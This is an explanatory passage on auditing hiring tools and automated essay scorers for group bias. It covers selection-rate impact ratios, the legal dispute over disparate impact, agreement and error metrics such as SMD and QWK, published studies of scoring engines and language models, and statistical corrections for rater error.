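5. The platform returns a set of profiles.
6. The analyst picks a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews and decides.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that is not statistically significant. An auditor who compared only these figures would have missed a gap at the shortlisting stage. For vacancies paying €15,000 to €24,000, analysts shortlisted 7.4% of women and 9.5% of men, a ratio of 0.79. For full-time jobs, they shortlisted 9.0% of women and 11.9% of men, a ratio of 0.76. The gap appeared mainly in these more desirable jobs, and women did as well as men in part-time jobs and in jobs paying under €15,000.

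The overall hiring figure is also less reliable than it looks because the agency does not systematically record what employers do with its shortlists. In the shortlisting figures, the same person can appear in many pairings, so treating each pairing as independent makes the results look more certain than they are, and a ratio of 0.79 is very close to the four-fifths (0.8) threshold. About 24% of records lack the candidate's gender. The audit also has no data on qualifications or experience, so it cannot show whether the women and men were equally suited to the vacancies.

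Comparing selection rates also cannot show who or what caused a gap. TalentClue let analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded which filters they used, and the company did not disclose how its software ranked profiles. A gap at the shortlisting stage could come from the candidate pool, the platform or the analyst. To identify the cause later, an agency has to log the searches and the profiles that each search leaves out.

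A selection rate cannot show the exclusion of people who are missing from its denominator. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, but the agency's data contain practically none. They may never have registered, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data. Either way, there is no rate to calculate for them, and their absence became clear only from a comparison with the city's labour force.

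Galdón-Clavell also found that the gap in shortlisting rates between men and women shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022. Overall shortlisting rates halved over the same period, from about 18% to 9%, which would shrink the gap in percentage points even if the impact ratio stayed the same. An auditor who tracks the gap over time should therefore report the impact ratio as well.

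### What selection rates leave open

A gap in selection rates, like a gap in essay scores, may come from a real difference in skill or from a faulty test, and in hiring the skill tested may also have little to do with the job. Bommasani and colleagues could not measure how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted success at work, so they do not conclude that any of the 156 employers broke the law.

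Equal selection rates don't guarantee fair treatment either. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and half of each group can do the job. A tool selects 50 people from each group, so the impact ratio is 1. In group A it picks 45 capable people and 5 others, but in group B it does no better than chance and picks 25 of each. A capable applicant therefore has a 90% chance of being selected in group A and a 50% chance in group B. An employer could unintentionally produce this result by taking a tool that works badly for group B and adjusting its scores until the selection rates match. An auditor could detect the problem only by comparing the tool's selections with some measure of quality, such as human ratings or later performance.

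### The dispute over disparate impact

US law has a procedure for handling the first of these uncertainties. *Disparate impact* is the doctrine that an employment practice can be illegal because of its unequal effects, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The Supreme Court adopted it in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a case about a company that required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither had much to do with doing the jobs. In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination.

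A disparate impact case has three steps. First, the worker must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and "consistent with business necessity". If that defense succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller impact.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) is the most forceful official attack on this doctrine. In this opinion, issued on 9 June, the Justice Department's legal advisers argue that almost every hiring practice affects some group more than another, so employers who fear lawsuits will make decisions by race to even out the numbers. Their main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after White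 candidates did better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was illegal discrimination because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. The advisers also object to the burden of proving that a test is job-related. For one common type of study, the 1978 guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation.

The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact only to detect hidden intent. Courts would presume that selection procedures are job-related, and an employer would lose at the second step only if a practice were irrational or arbitrary. A worker proposing an alternative would have to prove that it was just as effective and no more costly.

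In a published reply summarised by Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former leaders of the enforcement agencies argue that the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on intentional discrimination and on disparate impact as compatible. They say the opinion relies too heavily on a concurrence that Justice Antonin Scalia wrote alone in the New Haven case, and ignores how the majority reconciled the two bans. They also reject the presumption that selection procedures are job-related.

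The best argument for applying disparate impact law to automated scoring is that discrimination there is often unintended. A developer who fits a model to a company's favoured employees can reproduce an old preference without anyone wanting to. A law that prohibited only intentional discrimination would seldom reach such a model, however large the gap in selection rates. The worry that disparate impact law pressures employers to balance their numbers is also reasonable, since an employer can improve an impact ratio by adjusting scores as well as by building a better test, and gets equal credit for either if only the ratio is checked. Much depends on how courts handle the second step, in which the employer must justify the test. If they accept almost any business reason, a gap will rarely have consequences, but if they demand more proof than employers can afford, balancing the numbers becomes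 the cheaper defence.

The third step may be more practical for software than it was for paper tests, because a developer can train many versions of a model and look for one that predicts equally well with a smaller gap in selection rates. An outsider can rarely do this, and Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether pymetrics had such an alternative.

Federal agencies have already moved away from disparate impact. A 2025 executive order told them to give such cases lower priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department changed its regulations under Title VI, which bans race discrimination by recipients of federal money, arguing that the law covers only intentional discrimination. The government's personnel office then removed references to the 1978 guidelines from its federal hiring rules, effective 31 July 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From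 Federal Hiring Regulations*. Federal agencies must still use job-related procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, plans to concentrate on intentional discrimination through 2029, as AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission* explains.

The EEOC also intends to withdraw the 1978 guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that the commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. As of early December, the EEOC appears not to have issued a final rule.

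Withdrawing the Uniform Guidelines would remove the official source of the four-fifths rule, but employers could still be liable for discriminatory effects. *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (Daily Report, 2026) explains that the 1991 statute and the Supreme Court's precedents remain in force unless Congress or the Court changes them, so a Justice Department opinion does not affect them. Workers can still sue, and they would still use selection rates as evidence. Several states, including California and New Jersey, have also passed or proposed rules on discriminatory effects or bias testing in AI hiring tools. The employer that uses a tool will usually be the one sued, even if a vendor built it. Because the employer has to defend its own results for a particular job, the vendor's pooled figures are of limited use to it.

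## Comparing machine scores with human ratings, group by group

Unlike most employers, testing programmes can have trained people rate the same essays that an engine scores. The standard fairness check in educational testing compares the two sets of scores, first for all test-takers and then for each group. Nobody can observe an essay's true score, so the auditor uses an ordinary human rating, *H*, in its place.

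### Average difference and agreement

The **standardized mean difference** (SMD) shows whether an engine is generous or harsh on average:

SMD = (mean machine score − mean human rating) / standard deviation of the human ratings.

A positive SMD means the engine scores higher than people do. Some programmes divide by a standard deviation pooled from both sets of scores, so an audit report should give the formula used.

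An SMD of zero does not mean that the scores agree, because an engine could overrate half the essays and underrate the other half. **Quadratic weighted kappa** (QWK) measures agreement essay by essay:

QWK = 1 − *D* / *D*₀.

*D* is the average squared difference between the machine score and the human rating of the same essay. *D*₀ is the average expected if the machine scores were paired with the ratings at random. As with Cohen's kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, but the squaring makes a two-point disagreement count four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

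Here is an invented example on a four-point scale, in which the human ratings of all pupils have a standard deviation of 0.8.

| | Other pupils | English learners | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sample | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Mean human rating | 2.80 | 2.30 | 2.75 |
| Mean machine score | 2.81 | 2.18 | 2.75 |
| SMD | 0.01 | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| *D* | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| *D*₀ | 1.22 | 0.86 | 1.24 |
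| QWK | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

On average, the engine scores English learners' essays 0.12 points (0.15 standard deviations) lower than human raters do. Its scores also agree less closely with human ratings for this group, even though the overall figures look excellent.

The drop in QWK exaggerates the difference in scoring accuracy. English learners' scores are closer together, which makes *D*₀ smaller, so errors of a given size lower QWK more. If their scores were as spread out as other pupils', the same errors would give a QWK of 0.75. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) gives a real example, using essays from the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. The model put 76.5% of German speakers' essays in the right one of three proficiency bands, close to its average of 77.8% for all languages. Yet QWK for German speakers was 0.53,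 the lowest of 11 language groups, largely because hardly any of their essays were in the bottom band. An auditor who compares QWK between groups should therefore report *D* as well.

### Where the thresholds come from

David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and Jay Breyer published the most widely used thresholds in 2012:

- QWK between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70.
- It should fall less than 0.10 below the QWK between two human raters.
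- The overall SMD should be smaller than 0.15 in either direction.
- The SMD for any group should be no larger than 0.10 in either direction.

Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) give the first three in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*. Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019) give the stricter limit for groups in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*. They explain that a larger value calls for further evaluation, so it is not by itself a reason to reject the engine.

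These thresholds are conventions. The argument for 0.70 is that a correlation of 0.7 means machine scores account for about half the variation in human ratings (0.7² = 0.49), but there is no particular reason to require half. The thresholds also stay the same whatever the score is used for. Suppose a single essay decides who graduates, and the pass mark is at a group's average. If the scores follow a bell curve, an engine that marks the group down by 0.10 standard deviations cuts its pass rate from 50% to 46%. That would be hard to defend, though the same offset would hardly matter in classroom feedback. It would also matter much less on the English test that Casabianca and colleagues studied, where the one machine-scored question they examined was worth under 5% of the total marks.

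An engine can pass one threshold and fail another. *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) reports that an engine called PEG reached a QWK of 0.76 with a human rater. That clears the 0.70 threshold, but PEG fails the comparison with human agreement because two human raters reached 0.91 with each other. On a collection of essays where two people agreed at only 0.745, an engine with a QWK of 0.70 would pass both tests. Even an engine that does well on every threshold can predict true scores poorly, as happened with a question mentioned by Casabianca and colleagues that had a QWK of 0.86 and an SMD of 0.01.

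Small groups are also a problem because the 0.19-point margin of error calculated earlier for 50 responses is about 0.24 on the SMD scale in the example above, more than twice the limit for a group.

### Three ways to compare errors

Loukina and colleagues at ETS proposed three measures that separate questions the SMD combines. Each is based on the error on a response, *M* − *H*.

1. **Overall score accuracy** asks whether the errors are equally large in every group. The auditor fits a regression that predicts the squared error, (*M* − *H*)², from group membership.
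2. **Overall score difference** asks whether the engine is equally generous to every group on average. The regression predicts the error itself, so errors in opposite directions cancel out.
3. **Conditional score difference** asks whether people with the same human rating get the same machine score. The auditor first predicts the error from the human rating alone, then adds group membership and notes how much the prediction improves.

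Each measure gives an *R*², the share of variation in the errors that group membership explains. Zero means no difference between groups. The third measure is closest to the separation condition, but uses *H* in place of *T*.

An engine can pass the third measure and fail the second even if it treats both groups the same way. Suppose human ratings average 3.0 in group A and 2.0 in group B, and the engine moves every score a fifth of the way towards 2.5. An essay that human raters score 3 gets 2.9 from the engine, whichever group the writer belongs to. But group A's average drops to 2.9 and group B's rises to 2.1, so the engine appears to score A too low and B too high. Imperfect models normally pull scores towards the middle, because predictions closer to the average reduce their expected error.

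Now suppose the developer adds 0.1 to every score in group A and subtracts 0.1 from every score in group B. The average error is now zero in both groups, but the change has created the kind of unfairness that most people worry about. An essay that people rate 3 gets a 3.0 if its writer is in group A and a 2.8 if its writer is in group B.

Accuracy can differ between groups even when both of the other measures are satisfied. If the engine's scores are always off by 0.2 points in group A and 0.6 points in group B, and are too high as often as too low at every rating, the errors average zero in both groups. But the mean squared error is 0.04 in group A and 0.36 in group B, so luck affects the scores of group B much more.

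Loukina and colleagues showed the same conflict using 26,710 spoken answers from 4,452 people taking an English test, split equally among six native languages. One simulated engine added random noise to the human rating, so it could not favour any language. Its scores correlated at 0.83 with the ratings. Yet German speakers had an SMD of −0.13 and Japanese speakers 0.11, both beyond the limit. This happened because the German speakers' ratings were unusually high and the Japanese speakers' unusually low. When the researchers drew a sample with the same mix of ratings for every language, the SMDs fell below 0.02. A second simulated engine ignored the answers and predicted scores only from people's countries. Language explained 0.2% of the variation in its average error, but 20.7% once the researchers held the human rating constant.

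They then tested three versions of a real speech-scoring engine. The table gives the share of variation in errors that native language explained.

| Version of the engine | Accuracy | Average error | Error at the same rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model with 77 features | 0.2% | 1.7% | 6.2% |
| A separate model for each language | 0.3% | not significant | 13.5% |
| One model with 34 features | 0.4% | 4.5% | 3.0% |

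The separate models were the fairest by average error but the least fair in comparisons of people with the same human rating. For the third version, the team removed every feature that differed too much between language groups when people had the same human rating. Removing these 43 features reduced the correlation with human ratings only from 0.71 to 0.67. Madnani, Loukina and colleagues had already built this kind of feature check into RSMTool, a free program that also compares scoring errors by group (*Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring*, 2017).

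With the 77-feature model, Japanese speakers scored 0.33 points lower than Spanish speakers with the same human rating, even though the two groups' average errors did not differ significantly. Some of this gap may be an artefact of noisy human ratings. Two human raters correlated at only 0.66 on these answers, and matching people on noisy ratings makes an engine seem biased towards whichever group scores higher.

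Loukina and colleagues consider no measure more important than the others in principle. If several countries use an engine and never compare their scores, equal accuracy may matter most. But they would not accept an international admissions test that failed the third measure, and the same reasoning applies to a graduation exam. A zero average error for her group does not help an applicant whose essay gets a lower score than an equally good one by someone else.

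### What e-rater showed

ETS has for many years compared human scores with those of its engine, e-rater, by country and ethnicity. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, a 2012 study found that e-rater tended to inflate TOEFL essay scores for students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong. On the GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants, average human and machine scores nearly matched for most ethnic groups and countries. The exception was mainland China, as e-rater scored essays from there much higher than people did. Essays from Taiwan did not show such a large gap, so first language cannot be the whole explanation. Coaching might be part of it, if an engine gives memorised passages more credit than a person would.

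In *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, Ramineni and Williamson (2018) looked for causes of these differences in essays from an older version of the GRE. Human raters seemed to apply conditional rules, such as capping the score of an essay that lacked a clear argument. E-rater added up features using fixed weights, so strength in one feature could always make up for weakness in another. According to Barkaoui and Woodworth, the study also found that e-rater judged language less severely than human raters did. Two groups with the same average quality but different strengths could therefore get different machine scores.

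These gaps did little harm at the time because ETS used e-rater only to check human ratings on the GRE, with a set limit on how far the two scores could differ. Using e-rater as the only scorer would have been much riskier. The study does not establish whether the fault lay in e-rater's scores, the human ratings or both.

### Matching essays by their human ratings

**Exact matching** also compares people with the same human rating. The auditor calculates the gap in machine scores between two groups, such as girls and boys, at each human rating, then takes a weighted average of these gaps. Unlike the regression above, this method does not assume that errors change linearly as ratings rise.

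Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, used this method at Cambium Assessment, the Texas contractor. They trained XLNet, a language model from 2019, on persuasive essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12 and tested it on 10,356 other essays. Overall, its QWK was 0.864 and its SMD was −0.01, but two of the 15 essay topics had SMDs above 0.15, not counting a topic with only seven test essays.

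After matching, girls scored 0.06 standard deviations higher than boys, and Black pupils scored 0.07 lower than White pupils. Both gaps are within the usual limit of 0.10, but they were statistically significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction and widened differences that already existed in the human ratings. English learners and pupils from low-income families each scored 0.10 lower than their comparison groups. These larger gaps were not significant but are worth checking on more essays. Since each gap favours the higher-scoring group, noise in the human ratings may account for part of it.

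Kwako and Ormerod then tested whether the model's internal state contained information about the writer's group. A scoring model converts an essay into a long list of numbers, and its last layer turns these into a score. The researchers kept the rest of the model fixed and trained a new last layer to predict the pupil's group from the same numbers. Agreement between the predicted and actual groups, measured by kappa, was below 0.4 in every case except English learner status on essays about distance learning, where it reached 0.75.

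A prediction like this is a reason to investigate, but it does not show that the model uses that information in scoring. English learners' essays differ from others in ways that a fair engine should detect, such as grammar. A separate model that the researchers trained only to identify English learners from the text did about as well on that topic, with a kappa of 0.77.

### Language models and race

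ETS researchers tested GPT-4o, a general language model, on more than 13,000 essays. *Study finds anti-Asian racial bias in AI grading* (General, 2024) reported that the model's scores averaged 2.8, while human scores averaged 3.7. The gap was largest for Asian American students, who averaged 3.2 from the model and 4.3 from people.

Most of that 1.1-point gap has nothing to do with race, since GPT-4o scored the essays 0.9 points lower than human raters on average. The remaining 0.2 points could come from bias or from the model pulling scores towards the middle. Suppose its scores rise by two-thirds of a point for every extra point from human raters, whoever wrote the essay. A group that human raters score 0.6 points above average would then score 0.4 points above average from the model, as Asian American students did. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing the model's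 scores for Asian American students with its scores for other students who had the same human rating.

### Language models and English learners

Huang and Wilson applied all three measures to English learners. They used 541 essays that American third- and fourth-graders wrote in 2018, and compared PEG with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The current version of PEG, the successor to Ellis Page's program from the 1960s, combines deep learning with more than 800 text features. The language models received the scoring guide, instructions to reason step by step, and five marked examples.

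| Engine | QWK, other pupils | QWK, English learners | Extra variation explained by English learner status at the same rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEG | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.6% (not significant) |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.67 | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 1.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.9% |

PEG failed the first two measures and passed the third, while the language models did the reverse. Huang and Wilson conclude that the language models reduced the obvious disparities but left subtler ones.

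This may be too favorable to the language models. PEG had the widest gap in QWK, but it also agreed with the human rater on English learners' essays at least as well as any other system. The language models had narrower gaps partly because they scored everyone else's essays less accurately. The difference on the third measure is also small, at 0.6% versus 0.9%, although only one of these values reached significance.

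For the second measure, Huang and Wilson used the size of the error and ignored its direction. PEG's errors on a total score from 6 to 30 were about 0.7 points larger for English learners, but we cannot tell from this whether PEG scored them too high or too low. Loukina and colleagues' version includes the direction, so the two papers' results on this measure are not comparable despite its shared name.

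Errors can also be larger for one group because more of its answers are hard to score. In *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 on 304 answers that high-school students wrote in Hebrew to two biology questions. The models decided whether each answer contained ten required elements. They did well on answers that were almost entirely right or wrong, but disagreed with an expert much more often on partly correct ones. A second human expert showed no such pattern. With only two marked examples per element, GPT-4o disagreed with the expert on an average of three or more of the ten elements when answers contained four to six of them. More examples helped, and a smaller model trained on 669 students' answers did better still.

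The researchers did not compare demographic groups, but their results imply that if one group gives more partly correct answers, its scores will be less accurate even if the model cannot tell who wrote the answers. Auditors should therefore report errors at each score level as well as for each group. The remedy would be to score partly correct answers more accurately, not to adjust scores for the group.

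### First language and the problem of broad bands

Gayed's study is the largest recent test of whether a language model treats writers differently depending on their first language. It covers 12,100 TOEFL essays from 2006 and 2007, 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 languages. Gayed trained Gemma 3, an open model from Google, on 480 other essays and then used it to score these. The model scored in half-points up to 5, but the public data give only a low, medium or high band for each essay.

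Within every band, the model gave higher scores to speakers of European languages than to speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean, by about 0.2 points in the low band and about 0.3 points in the medium and high bands. This gap affected accuracy differently in different bands. In the high band, the model correctly placed 86% of German speakers' essays but only 52% of Japanese speakers', because it scored many of the latter as medium. In the medium band, it correctly placed 64% of German speakers' essays and 92% of Japanese speakers'. Overall agreement did not show these differences because it was similar for the two groups, at 76.5% for German speakers and 79.1% for Japanese speakers.

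The mix of languages in the training essays does not explain the gap. Korean speakers wrote 56 of those essays and Spanish speakers wrote 52, yet the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it.

The breadth of the bands might explain the difference. The high band runs from 4 to 5, and German speakers may cluster near the top of it while Japanese speakers cluster near the bottom. If so, the model was right to score them differently. Gayed acknowledges this possibility, and the published figures suggest it is quite likely. Ranking the 11 languages by their share of high-band essays gives almost the same order as ranking them by how generously the model scored them within bands, with a rank correlation of about 0.96. A fair engine would tend to produce this pattern when the bands are broad, but a biased one could too, so settling the question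 would require new ratings or the original ones, which are not public.

The gap runs in the opposite direction to e-rater's on the same test, where East Asian students got higher scores from the machine than from people. The engines are very different, which may be enough to explain this, but the comparisons also differ. The e-rater study compared group averages. With that method, an engine that pulls scores towards the middle will seem to score a low-scoring group too high. Gayed compared essays within broad bands, which makes an engine seem to score the same group too low. A single engine could therefore produce both results. Similarly, in Loukina and colleagues' data, German speakers came out below Spanish speakers on average error but above them at the same rating.

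*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) applied the three measures to engines that score French essays and found no differences by gender, language or writing task in the full data. Small differences by language and task appeared only among essays on which the human raters had agreed weakly. This suggests that those differences came partly from the human ratings.

### How much training data English learners need

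An engine may score a group inaccurately because its training data included few examples of that group's writing. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, tested this on 21 questions from California's eighth-grade science test, for which human raters score answers 0, 1 or 2. For each question, they trained four versions of the language model BERT on the same amount of data: one on only English learners' answers, one on only other pupils' answers, one on both in their natural proportions, and one on equal numbers of each.

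For questions with about 30,000 or 1,000 answers from English learners, none of the versions significantly changed the gap in average scores between these pupils and others. Two versions did for questions with only about 200 such answers. The median gap was 0.49 points in the human ratings, 0.37 with the equal mix and 0.14 with English learners' answers alone.

The version trained only on English learners had a smaller gap, but it was right about 54% of the time, compared with 76% for the version trained on the natural mix. A model that gave every pupil the same score would have no gap. This is why Guo and colleagues compare the machine's gap with the gap in human ratings instead of aiming for zero.

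Their reassuring result for larger datasets is weaker evidence than it seems, because they treated each question as one observation and had few questions. The middle category had five, so the p-value could not have been below 0.06 even if the engine had widened the gap on all of them. The largest category had six, and its result could have been significant only if the gap had shifted in the same direction on every one.

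Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, ran a more sensitive test on five questions from the same exam. They trained BERT on about 1,400 answers per question, roughly 200 of them from English learners, and tested it on about 30,000. They repeated the training ten times with different random starting points. On all five questions, the gap between English learners and other pupils in the share getting the top score was wider in the model's scores than in the human ratings. It was wider by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, or 3% to 9% of the gap in the human ratings.

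Guo and colleagues found no significant widening with a similar number of English learners and the natural mix. The two results are compatible, because their small-sample questions had only about 1,800 answers each, which made an effect of one percentage point almost impossible to detect. Wang and colleagues also looked specifically at top scores, where English learners were rarest.

They suggest that the widening arose because top-scoring answers from English learners were rare, making up less than 1% of the total. Training reduces the average error over all answers, so each kind of answer influences the model in proportion to how common it is. The model therefore learned what a top answer looks like almost entirely from other pupils, and may have treated their phrasing as part of what earns the mark. Adding artificial top-scoring answers in the style of English learners reduced the widening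 on four of the five questions, which is consistent with this explanation.

Comparing accuracy may not reveal this problem. Suppose the engine wrongly raises 2% of other pupils' answers to the top score and wrongly lowers 1% from it, while for English learners it wrongly raises 1% and lowers 2%. It makes mistakes about the top score on 3% of answers in both groups, but the gap between their top-score rates grows by two percentage points.

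## Allowing for error in the human ratings

Two trained raters often give the same essay different scores. This random error makes an audit less precise, and when an auditor matches essays by their human ratings, it can also make a fair engine look biased. A larger sample improves precision, but it also makes the false result look more certain.

### Splitting a rating into true score and error

The standard model treats a human rating as a sum:

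*H* = *T* + *ε*.

The symbol *ε* (epsilon) is the rater error, meaning how far this rater's score for this essay lies above or below the average of all qualified raters. It averages zero. If it is also unrelated to the true score, the variances (squared standard deviations) add up:

Var(*H*) = Var(*T*) + Var(*ε*).

**Reliability** is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from true scores, Var(*T*)/Var(*H*).

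Nobody can observe *T* or *ε* for a single essay, but two independent ratings per essay are enough to estimate their variances. Subtracting one rating from the other cancels the true score and leaves the difference between the two errors, so the average squared difference is twice the error variance. Suppose the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8 (a variance of 0.64) and the average squared difference between two raters is 0.384. The error variance is then 0.192, the true-score variance is 0.448, and the reliability is 0.448/0.64 = 0.7.

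The correlation between two raters' scores estimates the same quantity. *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* (Loukina, Madnani and colleagues, 2020) reports correlations from 0.63 to 0.85, depending on the writing task, in one public collection of essays.

### How matching creates a false gap

Suppose group A has an average true score of 3.5 and group B an average of 3.0, and human ratings have a reliability of 0.7 within each group. The engine is perfectly fair, meaning that in both groups, essays with a given true score receive that score from the machine on average. An auditor who doesn't know this collects all the essays that a human rater scored 3 and compares the two groups' machine scores.

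In group A, a 3 is a below-average rating. Some of these essays deserve it, but others are better essays that drew a harsh rater. Weaker essays that drew a generous rater are less common, because group A has fewer weak essays to begin with. The average true score of the group's essays at this rating is therefore above 3. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, the formula is

E(*T* | *H* = *h*, group) = group mean + reliability × (*h* − group mean).

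For group A this gives 3.5 + 0.7 × (3 − 3.5) = 3.15, and for group B 3.00. The machine scores have the same averages, so the engine seems to favour group A by 0.15 points even though it favours neither group.

When reliability is the same in both groups, the rating *h* cancels out of the comparison:

false gap = (1 − reliability) × (difference in group means).

The false gap is thus the same at every point on the rating scale, so averaging across the scale doesn't remove it. It always favours the group with the higher average, so the engine appears to widen an existing inequality. Collecting more ratings of each essay reduces the false gap, but slowly. In this example, averaging two ratings would raise the reliability to 0.82 and reduce the gap to 0.09 points, and reducing it to 0.02 would take ten ratings.

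Rater error could contribute to the gap in any study that matches people on single ratings. In the 2019 speech-scoring data of Loukina and colleagues, the average human rating was 2.29 for Japanese speakers and 2.92 for Spanish speakers. With these averages, the formula gives a false gap of roughly 0.2 points, out of the 0.33 that separated the two groups at the same rating. A biased engine would produce the same pattern, so this result does not show that rater error caused any of the gap. Distinguishing rater error from engine bias would require an analysis that corrects for the error.

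The simulated engine in that study showed no gap between languages at the same rating, but its scores were human ratings plus noise, so they contained the rater's error. A real engine scores an essay without seeing its rating, and the artefact arises because it does not share that error. The study's result therefore does not show that matching is safe.

### How group averages mislead in the other direction

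The SMD avoids this problem because it compares each group's average machine score with its average human rating, and rater error averages out. But as an earlier example showed, that comparison is misleading when an engine pulls scores towards the middle. Suppose the engine here also moves every score a fifth of the way towards the overall mean, which is 3.25 if the two groups are the same size.

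| | Group A | Group B | Engine seems to favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human rating | 3.50 | 3.00 | |
| Average machine score | 3.45 | 3.05 | B, by 0.10 |
| Average machine score at a human rating of 3 | 3.17 | 3.05 | A, by 0.12 |
| Average machine score at a true score of 3 | 3.05 | 3.05 | neither |

The same engine therefore looks biased against group A by one method and against group B by the other, even though it scores equally good essays the same way in both groups.

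Johnson and McCaffrey work out how large this effect is for the best straight-line predictor of true scores. Such an engine shifts a group's average towards the overall mean by

(1 − *ρ*²) × (distance of the group's mean from the overall mean),

where *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between machine scores and true scores. They also identify a case in which the SMD works properly. If a developer rescales the machine scores to have the same mean and spread as the human ratings, and they correlate with true scores as strongly as a single rater's do, a fair engine has an SMD of zero for every group. ETS often rescaled scores in this way when Williamson, Xi and Breyer recommended the SMD in 2012, so their advice made more sense then than it does for an arbitrary engine now. Yet testing programmes typically run or report only the SMD for each group, according to *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence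 in Educational Measurement* (2024).

The pull towards the middle can still harm people. Loukina and colleagues point out that their simulated engine would lower German speakers' average from 3.35 to 3.16, which matters if a university compares applicants scored before and after the switch. The remedy is to make the engine more accurate, especially at the top and bottom of the scale, rather than to search for something peculiar about how it handles German speakers.

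### Estimating differential prediction bias

To measure differential prediction bias, the auditor needs the gap at the same true score:

E(*M* | *T* = *t*, *G* = *a*) − E(*M* | *T* = *t*, *G* = *b*).

Johnson and McCaffrey give two ways to estimate it without observing *T*.

*Errors-in-variables regression* is an ordinary regression with a correction for rater error. For two groups it comes down to four steps:

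1. Estimate the error variance from the double-rated sample.
2. Within the groups, calculate the covariance of machine scores and human ratings, which measures how far they rise and fall together. Divide it by the variance of the ratings minus the error variance. The result is the slope, or how much the machine score rises for each extra point of true score.
3. Multiply the slope by the difference between the groups' average ratings. This is the gap in machine scores that the difference in true scores would produce by itself.
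4. Subtract this expected gap from the actual gap in machine scores. Whatever remains is the estimated bias.

In the example with the perfectly fair engine, the covariance is 0.448 and the ratings have a variance of 0.64. An ordinary regression omits the subtraction in step 2, so its slope is 0.448/0.64 = 0.7. This slope predicts a gap of 0.35 points, but the actual gap is 0.5, which produces the false difference of 0.15. The corrected slope is 0.448/(0.64 − 0.192) = 1, so the predicted gap is 0.5, the same as the actual gap.

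The other method, a *structural equation model*, describes the ratings and the machine scores together, with the true score as an unobserved variable:

*H* = *T* + *ε*,  *M* = *γ* + *λT* + *ζ*.

Here *γ* (gamma) captures how generous the engine is, *λ* (lambda) how strongly it responds to quality, and *ζ* (zeta) its remaining random error. The auditor fits the model twice. One version lets *γ*, *λ* and the variance of *ζ* differ between groups, and the other forces them to be the same for everyone. If the first version fits the data significantly better, the engine violates separation. To see how much this matters for a group, the auditor calculates

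(*λ*<sub>group</sub> − *λ*) × (group's mean true score) + (*γ*<sub>group</sub> − *γ*),

where *λ* and *γ* without a subscript are averages across groups, weighted by size.

This method can detect an engine that favors neither of two groups on average but scores one of them less consistently, which the regression would miss. However, its significance test assumes that scores are normally distributed, and scores on four- or five-point essay scales rarely come close to that.

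Johnson, Liu and McCaffrey (2022) proposed another approach in *Psychometric Methods to Evaluate Measurement and Algorithmic Bias in Automated Scoring*. It combines each response's human rating and machine score into a weighted sum that contains all the information the two scores carry about the true score, *T*. Conditioning on this sum, called a sufficient statistic, lets the auditor test for group differences without knowing *T*. The 2023 chapter does not establish which of the three methods works best.

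### A test on three reading questions

Johnson and McCaffrey tried their two methods on middle-school pupils' written answers to three questions about an animal's habitat and behaviour. Two questions asked for evidence from a passage and had about 18,500 answers each. The third asked pupils to argue which of two positions was more persuasive and had about 16,200 answers. A second person rated about 5% of the answers. The scoring engine was deliberately simple. It predicted the rating from which pairs of adjacent characters, such as "tw" or "pr", occurred in an answer.

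| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two human raters | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| QWK, machine and human | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Bias by errors-in-variables regression | significant | not significant (*p* = 0.13) | significant |
| Bias by structural equation model | significant | significant | significant |
| Gap between Asian and American Indian or Alaska Native pupils, in standard deviations | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

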